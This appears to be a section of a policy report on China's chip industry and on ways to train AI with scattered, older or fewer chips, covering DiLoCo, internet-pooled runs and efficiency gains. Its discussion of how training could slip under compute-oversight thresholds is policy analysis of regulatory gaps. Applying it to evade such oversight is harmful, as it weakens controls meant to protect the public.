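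In an early paper on chip controls, from about the end of 2019, CSET predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. It cited a shortage of skilled engineers, the difficulty of the technology and the advantages of established suppliers. The prediction still holds seven years later. It looks fairly safe for EUV, because even China's official target for 2028 is a working chip from a prototype, not a machine that factories can buy.

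The prediction is less reliable for immersion machines, because a Chinese machine can win orders from factories that ASML is not allowed to supply, even if it is worse than ASML's. CSET's point about skilled labour has also weakened, since China has offered foreign-trained engineers signing bonuses of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

### What SMIC can make

SMIC's best process, N+3, is the third version of its 7-nanometre generation. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone chip in June 2026 and found about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, according to TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*. SMIC reached that density without EUV, but its process is only partly a Chinese replacement because it still used ASML's immersion machines and American tools that SMIC had bought before October 2022.

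Reliable output figures are scarce. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, from May 2026, reports a goal of increasing 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. The target is ambitious, because capacity for all chips at 22 nanometres and below was expected to reach only 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, or somewhat more, in 2026. Huawei is also adding two factories of its own.

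Phones and AI chips compete for this capacity. Yu said that China's advanced factories could not meet fast-growing demand, including demand for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, although Huawei had just about enough capacity for its phones.

### Memory as the tighter limit

Chinese companies can no longer legally import high-bandwidth memory, and none of them yet makes it in volume. The problem is not a general weakness in memory. CXMT had 9.5% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest producer. HBM is harder because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If a stack has *n* layers and each has a probability *y* of being good and properly connected, the share of good stacks is:

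Y = yⁿ

CXMT's yield for HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, is only about 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. For a stack of eight layers, those yields imply success rates of roughly 84% and 96% per layer. That 12-point difference per layer means CXMT gets little more than a third as many good stacks as SK Hynix from the same number of attempts.

CXMT has sent samples of its HBM3E memory to several Chinese chip designers. In tests, the stacks performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT planned limited production by the end of 2026 and expansion in 2027. A packaging plant in Shanghai, also due by the end of 2026, would handle about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is one finished stack, a year's output would equip only 45,000 processors with eight stacks each. If it is a wafer, which holds many memory chips, the plant could supply far more.

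Huawei already sells a card with 112 gigabytes of HBM that it says it designed itself, but it has not said who manufactures the memory. It plans to present a design at an engineering conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). The source of the memory matters more than the design because a Chinese factory could increase production, whereas a stockpile will run out.

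The clearest estimate of how much memory limits output comes from SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire. It estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 AI chips at two dies each, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it had too little HBM. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 13 million memory stacks described earlier, unless other companies held much of the stockpile or Huawei was saving its share.

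Prices also suggest a shortage. Between early 2026 and September, the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and that of the older 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*, which draws on Reuters, attributes the increases to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms buy some of it on the grey market, often for several times what foreign buyers pay. HBM is scarce everywhere, so export controls did not cause the whole increase, but they explain why Chinese buyers pay so much more than others.

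### Huawei's processors

The Ascend 910C has a theoretical peak of about 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 76% of an H100's. DeepSeek's engineers found that it delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in practice. The theoretical peak of Nvidia's B200 is three times the 910C's.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of the 910C, while Nvidia's comparable rack holds 72 chips. If those are B200s, Huawei's system has about 1.8 times the peak speed:

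(384 × 752) ÷ (72 × 2,250) ≈ 1.8

This works for a single customer but uses up scarce chips quickly. Even on his most generous assumptions, McGuire expected Huawei to build fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable racks from Nvidia.

The two chips Huawei planned for 2026, the 950PR and the 950DT, have lower total processing performance than the 910C. The 950PR handles the first stage of answering a user's request, and the 950DT is meant for training and for generating answers. McGuire suggests that SMIC may be unable to make better chips in quantity, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier 910B and 910C processors. Huawei does not expect to sell a chip more powerful than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027.

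Software is less of an obstacle than it was. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported that developers found Huawei's programming tools unstable and poorly documented, and that many used Ascend chips only to run trained models. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 model, optimised for Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers. The release is good evidence that Ascend chips can run a large modern model, but not that developers can train one on them as easily as on Nvidia's chips.

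### LogicFolding and the claim for 2031

Huawei also hopes to improve its chips without finer lithography. Its LogicFolding method splits a circuit between two pieces of silicon, bonds them face to face and connects them with about 50 million vertical links. Signals travel shorter distances, so the chip can run at a lower voltage.

Huawei introduced the method in September 2026 in a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro. The company says that transistor density rose by 55%, from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre, and that power use at the same performance fell by 41 to 66%, depending on the part of the chip. No independent tests had confirmed these figures at launch. Huawei's starting figure of 155 million is 37% higher than the 113 million that SemiAnalysis measured for SMIC's best process, so Huawei and SemiAnalysis probably count transistors differently.

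The gain in density appears to come from counting both layers over the area of one. According to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*, the chip contains two pieces of about 121 square millimetres each, while an earlier Huawei chip needed one piece of about 122. Per square millimetre of silicon used, the density would be:

238 million ÷ 2 = 119 million

LogicFolding can therefore make a chip faster or more efficient, but it uses more silicon, which is a serious drawback for a country short of advanced wafers. However, one analyst of the chip thinks its second layer, which mostly holds memory circuits, was made with SMIC's older N+2 process.

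Huawei predicts that by 2031 the method will make its best chips as dense as those made with a 1.4-nanometre process. Reaching that density would not mean that China could manufacture at 1.4 nanometres. Huawei also plans to use the method in an AI chip, the Ascend 990, in about 2030. AI chips would be a harder test than phone chips because they run hotter and stacked layers trap heat, as Jacobs explains in *Huawei says it can build 1.4nm chips without ASML's most advanced machines*.

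### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

McGuire's analysis, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025, compares the two companies' total output of computing power. His median case follows the highest public estimates of Huawei's production, and his high case doubles them.

| Year | Huawei, median case (chips) | Huawei, high case (chips) | Nvidia (chips) | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
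|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | about 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | about 2% |

In the high case for 2026, Huawei makes 30% as many chips as Nvidia but only 4% as much computing power, so its average chip is about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's. That ratio falls to about a twentieth by 2027. Huawei's share falls even though its production doubles.

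Huawei's latest reported production target, from May 2026, was about 750,000 of its 950PR chips for the year. That falls between the 500,000 chips of the 950 series that McGuire assumed in his median case and the 1 million in his high case. But the memory shortage may have kept Huawei from reaching its target.

Other forecasts were lower. 950PRs are weaker than 910Cs, so 750,000 of them would amount to at most 570,000 H100-equivalents. IFP's comparison with H200 sales implied that all Chinese companies together would make only about 250,000 in 2026. In another early forecast for the year, Ascend chips would supply about a quarter of the computing power China acquired, and legally imported H200s would supply 60%. H200 deliveries were slow for much of the year, so China probably acquired less computing power than forecast, with Huawei supplying more than a quarter of it.

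In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman reached a conclusion similar to McGuire's. They expected China to stay at least one hardware generation behind, and at a substantial disadvantage in computing power, for at least the rest of the decade. They also stressed that Chinese developers could still train leading models, though at a higher cost.

### Whether controls slow China or speed it up

McGuire takes Huawei's small output as proof that export controls work. Others think the controls have sped up the development of China's chip industry. Merien calls the blockade a catalyst for China's EUV project. According to Centrum.cz's *Qualcomm uzavřel licenční dohodu s Huawei, koupí si i její patenty*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies nearly conceded in a 2026 analysis that sanctions greatly accelerated China's chip industry by pushing Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers.

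The timing of Chinese investment counts against the simplest version of that argument. In 2015, China made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan, and a 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weak point. Beijing was paying for a domestic industry years before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, and its campaign to recruit chip engineers from abroad began by 2019. But by then Washington was pressing the Dutch to withhold EUV machines and had blacklisted Huawei, so early controls may have encouraged the EUV project in particular.

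Demand for Chinese alternatives changed most after 2022. Chinese cloud companies that could buy Nvidia chips had little reason to put up with Huawei's software, and factories with ASML machines had little reason to test worse Chinese ones. Nvidia once had about 90% of China's AI chip market. Its chief executive put the share at 50% in May 2025 and at zero a year later. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. It has also organised and funded Chinese lithography suppliers and connected them with SMIC, according to *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026). American controls and Beijing's own limits on imports both contributed to this shift.

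However, the controls may not have caused the increase in spending. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan, about $19.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. High memory prices probably explain much of that, and CXMT can now use the money to build new factories whatever Washington does.

The evidence on chip quality is mixed. Blablová and Rahman found that the best foreign chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025, so controls did not freeze Chinese design. But TSMC probably made many of the better Chinese chips, including processors that Huawei obtained illegally, so the trend exaggerates what China could manufacture by itself. McGuire, who measures total processing performance, puts the gap at five times in late 2025 and expects it to reach 17 times by late 2027, when Huawei will depend on SMIC.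 If Huawei's published plans are accurate, this widening gap is strong evidence that controls on manufacturing slow China down.

China's production has grown fastest in ordinary memory and older kinds of chips, where it can use DUV machines and many of its own tools. It has grown most slowly in EUV lithography and HBM, which foreign governments restrict most tightly. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of controls from the difficulty of the technology, since EUV would have been hard to copy under any policy.

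Both sides can therefore be right about different periods. Controls have left China with fewer and weaker AI chips in 2026, but they have also given Chinese suppliers customers, which may make those suppliers stronger in the 2030s. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, quoted by Kwang and Lee in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, thinks controls slowed China at the leading edge in the short term, but that Beijing can keep paying for domestic chips without needing a profit. Stalin's government likewise mined uranium regardless of cost.

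Restrictions delay China longest where it has no substitute close to production, as with EUV machines, and less where Chinese firms already have something to sell. Chinese firms are now starting to reach that point with immersion DUV machines. ASML's finance chief has warned that the MATCH Act would push China to build its own tools, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. A ban on new sales and maintenance would hurt Chinese factories for several years, because only about 25 Chinese machines are due by the end of 2027, but it would also guarantee buyers for every machine that the Shanghai company can make.

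## Training with scattered, older or fewer chips

Chip controls are based on the assumption that a dangerous AI system needs many advanced chips in places that governments can find. A developer that cannot buy enough new chips might link chips at several sites, use older ones, or use training methods that need fewer chips.

Nobody knows how many chips a dangerous system would take. The oversight thresholds described earlier range from 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty to 10²⁶ in the 2023 US executive order. A 90-day run at 30% of peak speed would need about 430 H100s to reach the lower threshold and 43,000 to reach the higher one. MIRI chose a low limit partly because some capable models are only slightly above it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's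 open model gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴.

### Why training keeps chips close together

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of a batch of text. It then calculates gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's parameters (its internal numbers). The groups average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and start the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips update each other several times a second. If one group is slow or has a poor connection, all the others wait.

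The time for one exchange depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection:

time per exchange = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed

The factor of two is there because each site both sends and receives. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. With 32 bits for each parameter and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange takes:

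2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would last more than 5,000 years.

### Exchanging updates once in 500 steps

Sites can avoid most of this delay by working alone for longer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a method that works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
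2. Each site trains its copy for about 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. It compares its new parameters with the ones it started from and sends the difference.
4. The system averages the differences and uses the result to update the shared model. It also carries over part of the previous update, which works better than plain averaging.
5. Every site receives the updated model and the cycle starts again.

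DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 exchanges would fall to 470. The table shows the total time spent on exchanges, excluding the training itself. The last row assumes that sites also compress each number to 4 bits, as a later version of DiLoCo does.

| Connection | Bits per parameter | One exchange | Exchanging at every step | Exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 60 megabits a second | 32 | 8.3 days | 5,300 years | 10.7 years |
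| Business, 10 gigabits a second | 32 | 72 minutes | 32 years | 23 days |
| Business, 10 gigabits a second | 4 | 9 minutes | 4 years | 3 days |

Home connections would still be far too slow for a model of this size, but a good business connection would be enough. Each site would also need enough chips to hold and train a full copy of the model, so a single home computer could not serve as a site.

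The drawback of working alone is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. This did little harm in the original experiments. With eight groups of chips, Douillard and colleagues got slightly better predictions than ordinary training did with the same amount of computing. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. But their largest model had 400 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

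The loss also grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites later results in which going from one site to eight was as costly as losing a third of the computing power, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one:

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6

Google has since tested the approach on larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centres can provide. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

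Google's system sends small pieces of the model in the background while the chips keep working, and it doesn't wait for a site that has fallen behind. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the system's technical paper, finds that models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way did as well on standard tests as models trained the ordinary way. This is good evidence that the method works for small models, but no published result shows the same for a model near the frontier.

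### One company linking large data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that link their own data centres from communities that train models over the internet. Cloud companies have far more chips and can lay dedicated cables.

In November 2025 Microsoft said it had linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart. Each holds hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the sites can work together to train new models in weeks instead of months. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also describes the network as a way to assign different jobs to whichever chips are free, so the link doesn't prove that a single training run has used both sites.

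Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations that would need 10 gigawatts of power. Instead of finding that much electricity in one place, a company would build data centres near 23 American gas power plants with spare capacity and connect them with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The sites would exchange updates at every step, about every five seconds, without using DiLoCo. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

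Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single sites as long as they can get the power. A network of smaller sites adds points of failure, needs permits from many local authorities, and may not suit future training methods that require more communication.

Linking data centres makes it harder for inspectors to tell how large a training run is, because each site may look too small for it. The sites themselves would still not be easy to hide, since even the smallest in Epoch AI's plan would draw 300 megawatts, far more than most data centres. The new American rule on cloud rental already counts linked data centres together. A company that links its sites would still buy its chips from the same few suppliers, so a government could regulate it as before.

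A state breaking a treaty would probably choose much smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. They also suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips, so that the chips could send text to users but not exchange gradients with other groups. Methods like DiLoCo make such a limit harder to set because they greatly reduce the communication that training needs.

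### Pooling chips over the internet

Groups of strangers can also train a model together. A rough formula gives the computing involved:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. The table applies the formula to three of the largest documented runs and compares them with xAI's Grok 4. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any model when Epoch AI wrote in 2025.

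| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4's training compared with this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times as large |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as large |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times as large |

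Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest distributed training run to date. Covenant-72B later overtook it and, unlike the other two runs, was open to anyone. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds over ordinary internet connections. They sent only the largest changes, at 2 bits each, which reduced the data more than 146-fold. Software checked whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain system rewarded participants for useful work.

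The run was still small. At least 70 participants contributed over its whole length, but at most 20 did so in any one round. With 20 participants, a round covered about 236 million tokens, or 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations. Each round took a little over 21 minutes, so the network's speed was:

1.0 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 40 years at that speed. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, more than ten times as fast. That estimate seems too high given the settings that Lidin and colleagues published.

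The finished model was about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, almost three years earlier.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest ordinary runs have grown fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised training would close a thousandfold gap in about five years:

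ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5

The latest runs suggest slower progress. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 and followed about 15 months later, a growth rate of only about fivefold a year. At that rate, decentralised runs would never catch up. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but Epoch AI also doubts that the earlier growth can last.

Epoch AI doubts that people would contribute enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network is a more optimistic comparison. Its owners have invested about $30 billion in equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

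Training over the internet is harder to control than training across one company's linked data centres, because no single owner has most of the chips and a government has no obvious company to license or inspect. But the chips still come from the same factories. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s. That is just above the 16 that MIRI would allow outside inspected sites.

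Some projects do use more ordinary hardware. Pluralis Research splits a model's layers among many machines, so no machine has to hold the whole model and owners of consumer graphics cards can join. It has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model, about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B, through a volunteer network.

Slow connections matter less in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that scored well. Machines can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't have to wait for every update. Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. However, INTELLECT-2 started from a model that had already gone through ordinary training, and Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.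 As developers spend more of their computing on reinforcement learning, limits that cover only the first stage of training will miss a larger share of it. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover reinforcement learning too.

### How many old chips equal a new cluster

The table compares Nvidia's main AI chips from three generations. Each power figure is the maximum for an eight-chip server, divided by eight. The last two rows are for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 30% of peak speed.

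| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 16-bit operations a second | 312 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Power per chip (kilowatts) | 0.81 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| Chips needed | 137,000 | 43,000 | 19,000 |
| Power needed (megawatts) | 111 | 55 | 34 |

One B200 does the work of about seven A100s and uses a little over twice as much electricity as one A100. Matching 100,000 B200s would take about 720,000 A100s, which would draw about 590 megawatts instead of 180.

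The extra electricity that old chips need would add little to the cost of a training run. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 90 days of power would cost about $19 million for the A100s and $6 million for the B200s. The difference is small compared with the $520 million it would have cost to rent H100s for such a run at early 2024 prices. But the A100 cluster would be easier to detect, since it needs more than three times the power and seven times as many chips.

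Getting enough old chips is harder. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, for example, would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

More chips also mean more breakdowns. If each chip fails once a year on average, one of 137,000 chips will fail about every four minutes. In ordinary training, one failure can stop the whole cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates 150,000 chips with that failure rate. In the simulation, ordinary training uses only 72% of the cluster's time productively, or 88% if it can continue with fewer chips. Dividing the cluster into eight independent groups raises this to 98%, because a failure stops only one group.

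Training in independent groups also lets developers combine old and new chips. Google mixed two types of its own AI chips in one run, where the slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest. Without any group having to wait, the results were about as good as when every group waited for the slowest. But the model was small, and the difference in speed was much less than the sevenfold gap between an A100 and a B200. A developer could compensate by putting more chips in each group of A100s, but it would need those extra chips.

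### What DeepSeek's training cost shows

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer getting more out of limited computing power. In December 2024 it reported that the final training of DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. At $2 per chip-hour, this came to about $5.6 million. The training would have taken about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used.

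The $5.6 million covers two months of chip rental, not the much higher price of buying the chips. DeepSeek said that it also excludes earlier research and experiments, though many people took it to be the whole cost of the model. Still, the figure shows that a leading Chinese developer could complete a successful training run with far fewer chips than the largest American companies owned.

The number of operations is a better measure of efficiency than the cost. Training DeepSeek-R1, which was built from V3 and released in January 2025, took about a fifth of the operations estimated for GPT-4, released 22 months earlier. If the two models were equally capable, the computing needed would have fallen by a factor of about 2.4 a year. R1 was the better model, particularly at mathematics, so the real improvement was larger.

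In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. MIRI's assumption that it falls to a third each year is close to the middle of that range. The table applies the three rates to a run that needs 43,000 H100s for 90 days today.

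| Halving time | Improvement per year | H100s needed after three years | H100s needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 7,200 | 2,200 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1,900 | 240 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 290 | 10 |

After five years, the developer might need an expensive data centre or little more than a single server. A government therefore has very little basis for estimating how long chip controls can keep a particular capability from spreading, even if past progress is a good guide to the future.

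### Who gains most from efficiency

Better methods also help developers with the most chips. If a new technique makes training three times as efficient, a company with 100,000 chips can still train with ten times as much effective computing power as a company with 10,000. The smaller company can now build what the larger one built earlier, but the larger one can build something better. Large companies can also test more ideas, which makes them more likely to find the next improvement.

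Some improvements favour large runs even more strongly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that work equally well at small scale accounted for less than a hundredfold of it. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows as training runs get larger. Small developers have therefore gained less than the usual estimates suggest.

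A developer also needs chips to use the model after training. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter that the model uses, so the number of chips needed to run many AI agents at once is roughly:

chips = agents × tokens a second × 2 × active parameters ÷ (chip speed × share of peak speed achieved)

DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Suppose a million agents each produce 50 tokens a second, and the chips reach 10% of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for memory. They would need:

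10⁶ × 50 × 2 × 37 × 10⁹ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1) ≈ 37,000 H100s

That is almost as many chips as the 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs, and the developer would need them for as long as the agents work. A country that wants AI to do much of its research, programming or military planning therefore needs many chips, even if it trained its model with little computing power or copied someone else's.

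A small group of agents needs far fewer chips. On the same assumptions, the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking test would need about 45 H100s. OpenAI's models are probably larger than DeepSeek-V3, but even ten times as many active parameters would raise that to only about 450 H100s.
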